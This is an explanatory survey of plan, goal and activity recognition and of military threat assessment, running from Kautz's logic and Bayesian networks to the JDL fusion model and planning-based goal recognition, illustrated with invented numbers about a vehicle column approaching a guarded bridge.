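# Plan recognition and threat assessment from observed behaviour in surveillance and defence

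## What does it mean to infer a plan or a threat from behaviour?

Plan recognition means working out, from what someone has done so far, what they are trying to achieve and by what steps. Threat assessment means estimating how much danger they pose to something the observer wants to protect. A guard watching a car park does a little of both, as does a naval officer watching a radar screen, and software can do parts of the work. The two subjects developed separately. Plan recognition belongs to artificial intelligence, and its early researchers mostly wanted to understand stories, conversations and the users of computer systems. Threat assessment comes from military data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Both involve an observed agent (a person, vehicle, aircraft, ship or whole unit) and an observer, who may be a person or a program.

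Suppose that six vehicles driving east reach a junction and turn north, towards a bridge that the observer's side is guarding. A drone and a roadside camera record the turn. The observer needs to know what is moving, what it is doing, what the crews are trying to achieve and what harm they could do. A good camera comes close to settling what is moving, perhaps four trucks and two armoured vehicles, and the recordings show them driving in column at a steady speed. No camera records the crews' goal, so the observer has to infer it from movements that several goals would explain. The crews may mean to attack the bridge, or they may be on a patrol that happens to pass it. The harm they could do depends on their weapons and on how well the guards have dug in, as much as on their commander's intentions.

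### Activities, goals and plans

An activity is what the agent is doing now, such as driving in column. A goal is the state it is trying to bring about, such as holding the bridge. A plan is the structured set of steps by which it pursues the goal: drive up the north road, unload infantry behind the ridge, open fire, cross. Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) distinguish the three recognition tasks by their inputs and outputs in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

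Activity recognition takes a stream of sensor data and labels each stretch of time, and its main difficulty is the noise in the data. Goal recognition takes an ordered sequence of discrete symbols, such as "turned north" or "stopped", and produces a goal label, perhaps with a probability. It is difficult mainly because one observation can be evidence for several goals at once. Plan recognition takes the same kind of symbols and produces a structure containing the steps already done, the steps still to come and usually the goal they serve. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021), a review of the field, notes that goal recognition may be the better choice when speed matters and detail does not. For the guards at the bridge, "they are coming here" may be enough to raise the alarm, but someone who wants to intercept the column on the way needs to know its plan.

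Much of the research starts with symbols and assumes that they can be obtained from sensor data. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of methods for predicting what other agents will do, leaves out activity recognition and assumes that the observer has some means of identifying actions. That assumption is reasonable in a computer game, but in surveillance it skips a good part of the problem, since a drone's sensors may not be able to distinguish a stopped vehicle from a slow-moving one through haze.

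Whether something counts as an action or a goal also depends on how much of the plan one considers. In Van-Horenbeke and Peer's example, going to the bakery is an action towards getting bread, but it is also the goal of leaving the house and walking down the street. Likewise, reaching the ridge is the goal of the column's drive but only a step in an attack. A program could therefore report, confidently and correctly, that the vehicles are heading for the ridge without helping the officer decide whether to open fire.

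Freedman and Zilberstein (2019), in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, describe all these tasks in terms of a knowledge base, a sequence of observations and a list of hypotheses. The knowledge base holds whatever the observer knows or assumes about the agent and its surroundings. Recognition means using that knowledge to match the observations to a hypothesis. For the column, the hypotheses might be "attack the bridge" and "patrol the road", and the knowledge base would describe how this army does each. The knowledge base is sometimes a plan library, which stores descriptions of the plans the agent might follow, and sometimes a model of the world and the actions available in it, from which the observer can construct plans as needed.

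### The trouble with "intent"

"Intent" is the word officers use most in this context, but several researchers would like to drop it. In their tutorial, Mirsky and colleagues advise "Don't use this term" about "intent recognition", and add that nothing good comes from it. They object that people who use the term do not mean a plan, an action, a goal or a state, and do not agree on what they do mean. Some philosophers take an intention to be a commitment to carrying out a plan. Others take it to be a mental state in which an agent believes that certain actions will bring about what it desires and that it will perform them. In the military, according to the tutorial, intent is what the senior officer wanted to happen. Van-Horenbeke and Peer add that in language processing "intent recognition" commonly means something narrower, classifying a sentence by what the speaker wants.

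The advice has had limited success. The tutorial itself uses the word in its title, because the workshop series it belongs to has long done so. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) defines goal recognition as discerning an agent's intentions. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still lists plan recognition and intention recognition as other common names for goal recognition, although plans and goals differ.

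In defence, "intent" is a little more ambiguous than the tutorial suggests. When an officer speaks of a commander's intent, he usually means the purpose behind an order on his own side. In threat assessment, intent is the hostile or harmless purpose that an observer attributes to somebody else. This is coarser than a goal, because "hostile" covers an attack on the bridge, an ambush on the road behind it and a raid on the supply depot, which call for different responses. When a system is said to recognise intent, it is therefore worth checking whether it outputs a label such as "hostile", a particular goal, or a plan with steps and times.

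### From logic to probability

*The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) gave the field its name and the first clear statement of its task, which is to infer an actor's goal from a sequence of actions and organise those actions into a plan. The paper's system, BELIEVER, was a psychological theory of how human observers understand the actions of a single person. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen put the problem into formal logic, using cooking as their example and a library of recipes to search. That same year, *Plan Recognition for Airborne Tactical Decision Making* (Azarewicz et al., 1986) described a military prototype for interpreting the activities of enemy platforms.

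*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) uses a small example to show what logic could and could not do. Its library contains four plans: going hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting consists of getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank consists of getting a gun and going to the bank. Suppose an observer sees someone get a gun. Ordinary deduction cannot identify the plan, because the library describes what hunters and robbers do, not what everyone who gets a gun is doing. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so that every action must belong to some plan in it. The observer can now conclude that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to the bank, the two actions could belong to one robbery, or to a hunting trip and a separate plan to cash a cheque. Kautz also assumes that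 the observations belong to as few separate plans as possible, so the observer concludes that there is a robbery.

Kautz knew that people sometimes cash cheques on the way to a hunting trip, and his theory allows the conclusion of robbery to be withdrawn given the information that no robbery is taking place. Without that information, its conclusion is robbery, even in a town where hunting is common and nobody can remember a robbery. Kautz acknowledged that a major strength of the probabilistic approach was its ability to represent some plans as likelier than others before any evidence arrives. His method also assumed that a designer could write down in advance every way of achieving a goal, which suits stereotyped behaviour better than an enemy who devises new methods.

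Researchers turned to probability at about that time. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, Charniak and Goldman (1991) used rules to build a network of probabilities from a store of facts about the world, then evaluated the network to find the most probable plans. They were working on how to understand stories. According to Mirsky and colleagues, others applied related methods over the following years to drivers choosing lanes, people using office software and students solving physics problems.

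### Bayes' rule at the junction

These methods use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis after an observation. The rule combines the hypothesis's prior, which is its probability before the observation, with its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the observation if the hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the observation.

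Take invented numbers for the column. Before it reaches the junction, the observer gives attack a prior of 0.1 and patrol a prior of 0.9. Attackers would turn north with probability 0.8, because the bridge lies that way. Patrols turn north with probability 0.2. The vehicles turn north, and

P(attack | turn) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

Out of a hundred columns like this one, ten are attacking, and eight of those turn north. The other ninety are on patrol, and eighteen of those turn north. Eight of the twenty-six columns that turn north are therefore attacking. The turn is four times as likely in an attack as in a patrol, and it roughly triples the probability of an attack, from 10% to about 31%, but a patrol is still more likely. People who look only at how well the turn fits an attack tend to miss this.

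The calculation depends on its list of hypotheses. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) defines the problem so that the possible goals must be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. If the vehicles are carrying engineers to repair a culvert, the rule will still divide all of the belief between attack and patrol. Freedman and Zilberstein note that the case where no answer on the list is right is much harder to define in recognition than in planning. An observer who sees nearly equal probabilities can conclude that the evidence does not separate the candidates, but not that the true goal is missing from the list.

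Several reports of the same event can also be mistaken for separate pieces of evidence. The drone and the roadside camera both reported the turn. Someone who applied the rule once for each report would count the turn twice and get a probability of 0.64, and might well wake the general. The second report makes it more certain that the vehicles turned, but it doesn't make the turn stronger evidence of an attack.

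A Bayesian network represents such dependencies as a graph, in which each node stands for something uncertain and the arrows show which things directly influence which others. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. For the column, an arrow would run from the plan to the turn, and two more from the turn to the two reports, so the reports can affect belief about the plan only through the turn. Another node might stand for the state of the road ahead. If word comes that the road to the east has flooded, patrols now have to turn north as often as attackers do. Both likelihoods are then 0.8, and the probability of an attack drops back to 0.1. The vehicles' behaviour is the same, but the flood explains the turn, so the turn is no longer evidence of an attack.

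A dynamic Bayesian network repeats this graph at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next. The observer can then allow for a plan that moves through stages, or for an agent that changes its mind. If one patrol in twenty receives orders to attack between one look and the next, and no attacker turns back, the probability of an attack rises from 0.31 to 0.34 before any new observation, and 0.34 becomes the prior for what the drone sees next. In the simplest and oldest version, the hidden Markov model, the hidden state depends only on the state just before it, and each observation depends only on the current hidden state. Mirsky and colleagues describe using such a model to estimate the present state from all the observations so far, predict a future state, or revise an earlier estimate in light of later evidence. For example, an analyst who learns at noon that the vehicles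 unloaded infantry behind the ridge might revise her estimate of what they were doing when they turned at dawn.

An observer can estimate priors and likelihoods for drivers on a motorway by counting cases. For an attack on a particular bridge by a particular enemy, there may be few or no cases to count, so someone has to estimate them by judgement.

### Agents that know someone is watching

So far the column has behaved as if nobody were watching. Researchers call it keyhole recognition when the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to being observed. In intended recognition, the agent wants the observer to understand and shapes its behaviour accordingly. Kautz traces both terms to work by Cohen, Perrault and Allen in 1981. In the remaining case, which Mirsky and colleagues call adversarial, the agent obstructs the inference by concealing its actions or by performing some that are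 meant to confuse.

A shopper on a security camera is usually a keyhole case. An airliner that keeps to its filed route and answers the radio is cooperating. An attacking column has good reason to obstruct the observer. If its commander knows how often patrols turn north, he can have attacking columns turn north equally often. The likelihood of a north turn is then 0.2 for both, so the turn carries no information and the probability of an attack stays at 0.1. An observer who saw the turn and still used the old figure of 0.8 for attacks would overestimate that probability, even with correct reasoning, because the opponent has changed his behaviour.

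These are properties of a relationship, and they can differ from one signal to the next. In the NATO keynote *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, Steinberg (2006) observes that enemy radars "report" who and where they are to anyone listening, generally with no attempt to deceive, though the same enemy may also put out decoys. The observer has to estimate even whether an agent is cooperating, since an attacker can imitate a harmless agent that wants to be understood.

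Van-Horenbeke and Peer distinguish cases in which the observer only watches from those in which it acts to make recognition easier, by moving a sensor, changing the surroundings or questioning the agent. Warships hail unidentified aircraft for this reason. An answer can help a great deal, but silence is harder to interpret, as in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that had failed to respond to the cruiser's challenges.

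### From a plan to a threat

Military engineers usually place these inferences within the JDL data fusion model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US committee that oversaw defence research. A subgroup drew up the model in the late 1980s so that people building very different systems could talk about the same functions. It divides data fusion into numbered levels. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) gives short definitions of these levels that are still useful, and the column illustrates them here.

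| Level | What the work is about | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0, signals | Features in raw sensor data | Moving shapes in the drone's video |
| 1, objects | Identity, position and motion of single things | Six vehicles, each with a track (its estimated path over time) |
| 2, situation | Relations among things | The vehicles form one unit and are closing on the bridge |
| 3, impact | Consequences for the observer's side | The bridge could fall within the hour |
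| 4, process refinement | Control of sensors and processing | The drone goes to look behind the ridge |

Level 3 was originally called "threat", but later versions broadened it to "impact" so that the model would also fit civilian uses. Level 4 has always fitted awkwardly, because steering a drone is a decision and the other levels are estimates; Llinas and colleagues class it as resource management. The levels also don't have to be followed in order. An observer may go straight from a single track, such as an incoming missile, to its likely impact without first working out the wider situation. Blasch, Llinas and colleagues (2023), who helped shape the model, concede in their retrospective *Evolution of the JDL Model* that the word "levels" can mislead. They write "We made it up" to discourage too much reverence for the scheme.

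The model does not assign plan recognition to a single level. The 2004 definitions place intent at level 2, among the relations between things, while the 2023 account places courses of action at level 3, along with outcomes. Many versions of the model refer to "level 2/3". A more important difference, which Steinberg sets out, is in the kind of knowledge involved. Tracking a vehicle relies on physical models, in which engineers can have high confidence, and it is fairly clear which sensor reports are relevant. The higher levels rely on weaker models of how people and groups behave, and evidence can come from anywhere, including a newspaper. A tracking program can safely assume that a truck will not accelerate to the speed of sound, but few assumptions about what a commander will do are as safe.

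A recognised plan is only part of a threat. Steinberg, following Eric Little and Galina Rogova, treats a threat as the potential for harmful action and as a product of the agent's capability, opportunity and intent. Capability covers weapons, materials, skills and means of delivery. Opportunity covers access to the target and the target's weak points. Intent covers broad objectives such as security or revenge, the choice of means, and the desired targets and effects. An older formula, "threat = capability × intent", omits opportunity. Greenhough (2016), in *The origin of threat assessment*, recalls that her colleagues widely accepted it when she was a defence analyst. The three-term version is now used well beyond air defence. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* of the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining calls it a "threat triad" and uses it to help clearance teams judge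 what kinds of improvised bomb they are likely to meet.

For the column, plan recognition supplies most of the evidence about intent, so the figure of 0.31 belongs under that factor. The two armoured vehicles bear on capability, and the state of the guard at the bridge bears on opportunity. Multiplying the factors is sensible in one respect, because an enemy with no weapons or no way of reaching the target poses no threat of attack, whatever he intends. The product is less reliable as a number, because the factors depend on one another. A commander who finds the bridge unguarded is more likely to decide to attack it, so an observer who scores the factors separately and multiplies them may count the missing guard twice. Steinberg's own list has a similar overlap. It puts the agent's assessment of the target and of possible retaliation under opportunity, although these are also reasons for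 forming the intent.

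## How are noisy observations matched to a set of known plans?

The oldest approach is to list in advance every plan the agent might follow, discard those that do not fit what it has done, and rank the rest by probability. Albrecht and Stone describe the usual form of such a plan library as a hierarchy. Top-level goals break down into sub-plans, which may break down further, and the lowest level contains the primitive actions that a sensor could detect. A library can also record the order in which steps must come and what must be true of the surroundings before an agent can take each step.

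In a library for the guards at the bridge, "attack the bridge" might consist of driving up the north road, unloading infantry behind the ridge, opening fire and crossing. Unloading infantry would break down into stopping, lowering the tailgates and climbing the slope on foot. The entry for a patrol would start with the same drive, and if patrols sometimes stop behind the ridge for lunch, it would include that stop too. A column that drives up the north road and stops behind the ridge fits both entries, so the guards still need a way to choose between them.

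### Plans that fit equally well

Kautz and Allen's logical method looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that covers all the observed actions. If several sets are equally small, Kautz lets the observer conclude only what is true in all of them. The guards would learn nothing new, because they could conclude only that the column is attacking or patrolling.

In *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, Pynadath and Wellman (1995) retell an example from Charniak and Goldman in which the same actions fit two plans. Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He may be taking a trip or about to bomb an aircraft. Each explanation involves one plan, so a rule that prefers fewer plans cannot choose between them. Most readers never think of the bomb, because people take trips far more often than they bomb aircraft.

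Charniak and Goldman responded by putting that knowledge into the calculation. Their program builds a Bayesian network from the plans that could explain the observed actions. Each top-level plan is a root with its own prior probability, and its steps sit below it. As an invented example, suppose that a million people take trips for every one who carries a bomb, and that both kinds of traveller always pack a bag and go to the airport. After Jack arrives, the odds are still a million to one in favour of a trip. Both plans involve the actions he has taken, so the ranking comes entirely from the priors.

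That is the right answer for Jack. But a designer who can only guess at the priors gets a ranking where Kautz's program would have reported a tie, and may not notice how little evidence supports the ranking.

### A soldier moves, takes cover and hides

Huber, Durfee and Wellman (1994), in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, built their network before the observations came in, whereas Charniak and Goldman built theirs afterwards. They built it from plans written in a language that a robot could execute. Each plan has a purpose, a procedure and a context (the conditions under which it applies). They reasoned that a team member who knows how to carry out a plan should be able to use the same knowledge to recognise when a colleague is carrying it out.

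The example is a reconnaissance task for two soldiers. One moves to the next stop on the route while the other watches from cover, and then they swap. Each move is called a "bound", and the plan for it is to move to the next stop and then find cover. Two other plans apply only when an enemy is near. One is to hide in foliage or behind an object. The other is to attack by moving into range, aiming and firing.

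The translation into a network follows fixed rules:

- Each goal becomes a node with three possible values: inactive, active and achieved. Each primitive action becomes a node with two, performed and not performed.
- Arrows run from a goal to its actions, because adopting the goal is what causes them, and from each action to the next one in the sequence.
- Between alternatives, such as hiding in foliage and hiding behind an object, an arrow makes belief in one reduce belief in the other. Another such arrow connects the two top-level goals.
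- A further node represents the context, here the presence of an enemy.
- Each action also has an evidence node, which stands for what the observer saw.

Noise enters the network through its evidence nodes, which represent sightings separately from actions. An observer may easily see that a soldier has entered a grove of trees but find it much harder to know that he went in to conceal himself. The plans contain no probabilities. Huber and colleagues suggest that a designer could supply them by judgement, estimate them from how often actions occur, or assume that all alternatives are equally likely.

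Soldier A now watches soldier B. The table gives A's beliefs about B's two possible goals, as Huber and colleagues report them.

| What A sees | Performing a bound: inactive / active / achieved | Dealing with an enemy: inactive / active / achieved |
|---|---|---|
| B arrives at the next stop | 0.19 / 0.69 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.49 / 0.09 |
| B then moves into cover | 0.00 / 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.32 / 0.06 |

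After B arrives, a bound is the better explanation, but the network still gives a probability of 0.58 that B is dealing with an enemy or has already done so, because that goal has a high prior. When B moves into cover, A becomes nearly sure that the bound is finishing, and the probability of the other goal falls to 0.38.

Suppose instead that B had left the route and gone into some foliage. The network then assigns a probability of 0.51 that hiding is active, 0.46 that it has been achieved, and 0.64 that B has detected an enemy, so A should go and help. B ends up among the bushes in both versions, but A reaches a different conclusion because the steps leading there differ.

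The results depend heavily on the probability tables. After B's arrival, the two goals have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.58 of being active or achieved. These add up to 1.38, so the network must assign a probability of at least 0.38 to B pursuing or having achieved both, despite the arrow that sets the goals against each other. Similarly, if soldiers hid only after detecting an enemy, the probability of a detection would have to be at least 0.97, the probability of hiding, but it is 0.64. The tables evidently encode these rules as tendencies. That may well be sensible, since soldiers also hide for other reasons, but an officer who saw only the output could not tell that the rules were tendencies.

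The soldiers are hypothetical, so the example illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show how often it would be right. They are also teammates who have learned the same procedures. An observer of an enemy has to take the plans from captured manuals, past battles or an analyst's judgement, and is likely to get some of them wrong.

### What the agent could see

Pynadath and Wellman give context a larger role than the network for the two soldiers does. In their account, an agent chooses a plan that serves its preferences, given its beliefs about its surroundings and the actions available to it. The state of the world is therefore evidence about the plan even before the agent acts. If Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation, the bomb becomes a more plausible explanation of his packed bag.

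They tried this on motorway traffic. A driver in the middle lane of three sees the car behind move into the right-hand lane. That car may be about to pass on the right, may simply be changing lanes or, very improbably, may be about to exit. Drivers in the model prefer to pass on the left, so the network assigns a probability of 0.64 to a plain lane change and 0.35 to a pass. The observing driver then notices another car ahead and to the left, which blocks the usual way past. The probability of a pass rises to 0.53, or to 0.61 if there are no other cars nearby. The increase comes entirely from what the driver behind could see, since that driver has done nothing new.

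The same example shows that recognising a plan is different from predicting the next move. With the left side blocked, a pass is the most probable plan, but the car's most probable next position is still the right-hand lane, at 0.51 against 0.48 for the middle lane, because a driver who means to pass may have to wait for a gap. Similarly, guards who recognised an attack could be wrong to expect the column to leave its cover at once.

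In this account, the agent acts on its beliefs about the world, which can differ from the facts. Pynadath and Wellman point out that a diplomat on board makes a flight a more attractive target only if the bomber knows about him, and that a false rumour would have the same effect. In their traffic model, they assume that drivers see everything correctly. An observer at the bridge could not assume this of the column's commander, who may think the bridge is unguarded when it isn't.

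Five years later, *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2000) dealt with observations that keep arriving. Charniak and Goldman had designed their network for stories, which contain few events. A traffic camera reports positions for minutes or hours, and a network with nodes for every report soon becomes too large to use.

The new method describes plans as a grammar describes sentences. "Drive" can expand into "pass" followed by more driving, "pass" can expand into "pass on the left", and "pass on the left" can expand into a move left and then a move right. The probability of each rule depends on the current state, whereas in an ordinary probabilistic grammar it is fixed. For example, passing becomes unlikely when the car in front is already going faster than the driver wants to, or when the driver's exit is near.

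The full traffic model has 14 plans, 7 actions and 15 state features, three of which are the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. A general dynamic Bayesian network for the same model would have to track more than 10²⁵ combinations. Pynadath and Wellman avoid this by using the structure of the grammar. Given the state, they can store beliefs about each level of the plan separately, and they consider only states consistent with the observations. In their test, that left 18 of about 6 × 10¹⁴ states, and an update took one second on a workstation of the time.

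The saving depends on the observer seeing most of the state. Running time grows with the square of the number of states that remain possible, so a hidden trait with three values would make each update take about nine times as long. The grammar also requires the steps of a plan to come in a fixed order and cannot, in general, represent two activities at once. Pynadath and Wellman built a second model for air combat, which ran even faster because the observer could see the whole state. But they conceded that the grammar was too limited to model a real opponent, whose behaviour depends on what the observer does. They measured size and speed but reported no test of how often either model identified the right plan.

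### Noisy cameras and layers of policy

These traffic examples assume that the sensors make no mistakes. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, drop that assumption. They also replace the fixed plan with a policy, a rule that chooses the next action according to the current state. A top-level policy such as "leave by the left entrance" selects a policy for the current part of the building, which selects one for the current room, and so on down to single steps. When a lower policy ends, the one above it selects another. The agent's true position is hidden, as in the hidden Markov model of the previous section, and the observer receives only unreliable reports of it.

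The model therefore contains three kinds of uncertainty. A policy can lead to different sub-policies, the same action can have different outcomes, and the camera can be wrong about where the person is. The observer wants the probability of each policy at every level. Ten levels with three policies each give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations to follow, and each extra level triples the number.

Bui and colleagues avoided this problem by combining sampling with exact calculation. If the observer knew exactly where the person had been and when each policy had started and ended, the levels would form a simple chain, and an exact calculation would be quick. The observer knows neither, so the program uses a particle filter, which keeps many sample histories of positions and endings and gives more weight to those that agree with the camera reports. For each sample history, it then calculates the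 probabilities of the policies exactly. Because it does not sample the policies themselves, the accuracy of the estimate does not deteriorate as the hierarchy gets taller.

To reach the same accuracy, this mixture of guessing and exact calculation needed roughly an eighth of the computing time of plain sampling in a simulated building, and about a fifth with real camera data. "Accuracy" here means how closely repeated runs of the program agreed on a probability, not whether the program was right about the person.

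The real data came from six fixed cameras covering a corridor, two offices and a computer laboratory. The system received about two position reports a second and processed them in real time on two ordinary computers. As one man walked towards the left entrance, the probability that he would leave by it rose. He then turned into the laboratory, and the probability stayed level while he was there, because the library contained only one policy for the whole laboratory and his movements inside gave no evidence about which exit he would use. It dropped when he came out and went the other way into an office, and approached 1 when he finally headed for the left entrance. When he reached one of the servers, "using the machine" and "passing through" were equally probable, but "using the machine" became more probable as he stayed there.

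These are sensible inferences from poor data, and the server example shows that standing still can be as informative as moving. But Bui and colleagues illustrate the system with two people's paths and give no error rate for a larger group. The visitors also had no reason to hide where they were going.

### Several plans at once

Bui and colleagues left for future work the common case of an agent that switches back and forth between plans. In *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008) give the example of someone who looks after a small child, does the laundry and cleans the kitchen during the same hour. Methods borrowed from language processing do not allow for this, because people do not interleave the words of several sentences when they speak.

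Geib and Goldman's approach goes back to *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999), which centres on how an agent carries out its plans. An explanation is a set of plans, with every observed action assigned to one of them. The program starts with an empty explanation. Each action it observes may be the next expected step of a plan already under way, the start of a new part of such a plan, or the first step of a new plan. The program makes a separate copy of the explanation for each possibility and drops any explanation that cannot account for the action.

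Each explanation then gets a weight, which is the product of three things: the priors of its goals, the probability of the methods the agent chose for reaching them, and the probability of picking each observed action from those open to the agent at that moment. Geib and colleagues assume that all the actions open at a given moment are equally likely. The probability of a goal g is the weight of the explanations that contain it as a share of the total:

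P(g | observations) = (sum of the weights of explanations containing g) / (sum of the weights of all explanations).

Kautz's example of the gun and the bank shows what difference this makes. Suppose that hunting has a prior of 0.05, cashing a cheque 0.1 and robbing a bank 0.0001, and that each plan's steps come in a fixed order. Someone gets a gun and then goes to the bank. There are three explanations:

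| Explanation | Goal priors | Choice of actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robbery | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| A hunting trip and a cheque | 0.05 × 0.1 | ½ × ½ | 0.00125 |
| A robbery just begun, and a separate cheque | 0.0001 × 0.1 | ½ × ½ | 0.0000025 |

A robber with no other errand has only one possible next step each time. Someone with two errands has a choice of two, which is where the halves come from. Robbery appears in the first and third explanations, so its probability is 0.0001025 / 0.0013525, or about 8%. With these invented priors, the person is much more likely to be a hunter who needs cash, whereas Kautz's rule of fewest plans would have implied a robbery. Still, 8% is about 800 times the prior probability of robbery, which may be enough to concern the bank.

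This flexibility greatly increases the number of explanations. If every new action could belong to either of two plans under way, the number of explanations doubles with each action, reaching 1,024 after ten actions and more than a million after twenty. Steps that can come in any order add further possibilities, since five such steps have 120 possible sequences. Geib and colleagues avoid listing these sequences by recording only the orderings that a plan requires, but each way of assigning an action to a plan still needs its own explanation.

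Noise further increases the number of explanations. If the drone over the north road cannot distinguish ammunition from rations as the crews unload, a program that keeps both possibilities has to follow each through every explanation. Accepting one reading as fact can be worse. The 2008 algorithm discards any explanation that does not fit an action, so a single false report can eliminate the correct explanation.

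Researchers have mostly responded by storing less. The 2008 program, Yappr, keeps only the unfinished edge of each plan, because new actions can attach only there. This makes each copy smaller but doesn't reduce the number of copies. *SLIM* (2017), which presents a later recogniser, describes other compromises. One method calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of each goal and uses them to discard parts of the search. Another uses a more compact kind of grammar that cannot express complete plans. *SLIM* criticises Yappr for also outputting only goals. This is slightly unfair, because Yappr records which rules it has used, and a program can rebuild the full plan from that record.

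Albrecht and Stone describe a program by Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka that marks the parts of the plan library that match each observation and works out complete explanations only on request. This suits a guard who checks the screen only occasionally, but there may still be a great many explanations if he asks for all of them.

### When the plan is not in the library

All these methods, including the probabilistic ones, can only choose among plans that somebody has written down. In Pynadath and Wellman's traffic network, a driver who swerves right to avoid a fallen ladder can only be classified as changing lanes, passing or leaving the motorway, because every other plan has a probability of zero. Albrecht and Stone list incompleteness among the main drawbacks of plan libraries, along with the tedium of writing them.

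An obvious remedy is to add a hypothesis called "other". We can test this on the column from the previous section, again with invented numbers. "Other" gets a prior of 0.05, which shrinks the priors for attack and patrol to 0.095 and 0.855. If a column with some unlisted purpose would turn north half the time, "other" has a probability of about 9% after the turn. The column is in fact made up of engineers who have come to repair a culvert. The vehicles then stop there and unload timber, which attackers and patrols would each do one time in a hundred.

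The new probability of "other" depends on how often a column with an unknown purpose would stop at a culvert and unload timber. If the observer estimates one time in a hundred, "other" stays at 9%. At one in twenty it rises to 34%, and at one in five to 67%. The observer has little basis for choosing among these figures, because nobody can count cases of a plan that nobody has thought of. Including "other" still keeps the program from dividing all of the probability between attack and patrol, and a rise in it can prompt someone to take a second look. This is similar to anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour without identifying the plan behind them.

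"Other" is also an unreliable sign of an unknown plan. A faulty sensor that reports timber where there is none raises its probability as much as real engineers would, while an enemy with a new plan that uses familiar steps may not raise it at all. If raiders drive, halt and unload exactly as patrols do, every observation fits "patrol" and the program assigns that plan a steadily higher probability.

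Even when "other" is correct, it doesn't help predict where the column will go next, because it has no steps. The category becomes more useful when a designer specifies behaviour that it covers. Bui and colleagues wrote a policy for walking around, which allowed their system to recognise a visitor who was wandering around the laboratory with no particular destination. That works for kinds of aimlessness that a designer can foresee. For purposeful behaviour that nobody has foreseen, the observer needs a way to construct plans from a model of what the agent can do, though even that usually requires a list of possible goals.

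## Can a goal be inferred without a list of known plans?

A goal can be inferred without a list of known plans by using a planner. This is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions, each with its conditions, effects and cost, and searches for a low-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used planners to generate plans on demand instead of storing them in a library.

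The first version of Ramírez and Geffner's method kept a goal only if one of the optimal plans for it fitted the observations. In one example, an agent in a building may be heading for any of three rooms, and the observer sees two of its moves. Two of the rooms have a shortest route that includes both moves, so the program keeps those and discards the third. The test is strict, because one wasted step can eliminate every goal, including the true one. A year later, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaced the test with a probability for each goal.

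### The cost of acting as observed

For each goal, the planner now finds two plans: the cheapest that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the cheapest that doesn't. The difference in cost determines the likelihood of the observations O given the goal G:

D = (cost of the cheapest plan that fits O) − (cost of the cheapest plan that does not)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βD))

If D is negative, the observed actions lie on the best way to the goal, and if it is positive, an agent with that goal had a better plan available. The formula follows from assuming that a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost. Each of the two plans gets the weight exp(−β × cost), and the likelihood is the first plan's share of the total weight.

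Suppose a truck takes the north road and may be going to a depot or a town. The two goals have equal priors, and β is 1.

| Goal | Cost by the observed route | Cost without it | D | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Town | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The posterior probability that the depot is the goal is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.05), or about 0.95, and calculating it did not require anyone to describe a trip to the depot in advance.

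The comparison with plans that don't fit also separates goals that the first version would treat alike. Ramírez and Geffner imagine an agent on a grid with one possible goal directly above it and two others above it to the left and right. The agent's first move is upwards, which fits a shortest route to all three. Starting any other way would add two steps to the route to the middle goal, but an agent heading for a side goal could start sideways towards it without lengthening the route. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 for the middle goal and 0.5 for each side goal, which give posteriors of 0.47 for the middle goal and 0.27 for each side goal.

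Ramírez and Geffner use an unmodified planner. They add a fact to its description of the world that becomes true only once the observed actions have happened in order. The planner produces a plan that fits the observations when this fact must be true at the end, and one that doesn't when it must be false. It fills in any actions the observer missed. It can also find a joint plan for two goals, which is difficult with a plan library because a good plan for both may not be a combination of the plans for each.

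The method simplifies the probability calculation by comparing only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that does not, ignoring how many plans there are of each kind. If four equally good roads lead to a goal and the agent takes one of them, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, although an agent choosing at random would take that road a quarter of the time.

### What β assumes about the agent

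The constant β expresses how strongly the observer expects the agent to keep costs low. When β is 0, cost makes no difference and the depot's probability stays at 0.5. With the same evidence, its posterior is 0.56 when β is 0.1, 0.80 when β is 0.5, and above 0.99 when β is 2. β also depends on the unit of cost. If the observer measured the routes in units a tenth as long, every D would be ten times larger, and β would have to be ten times smaller to give the same posterior.

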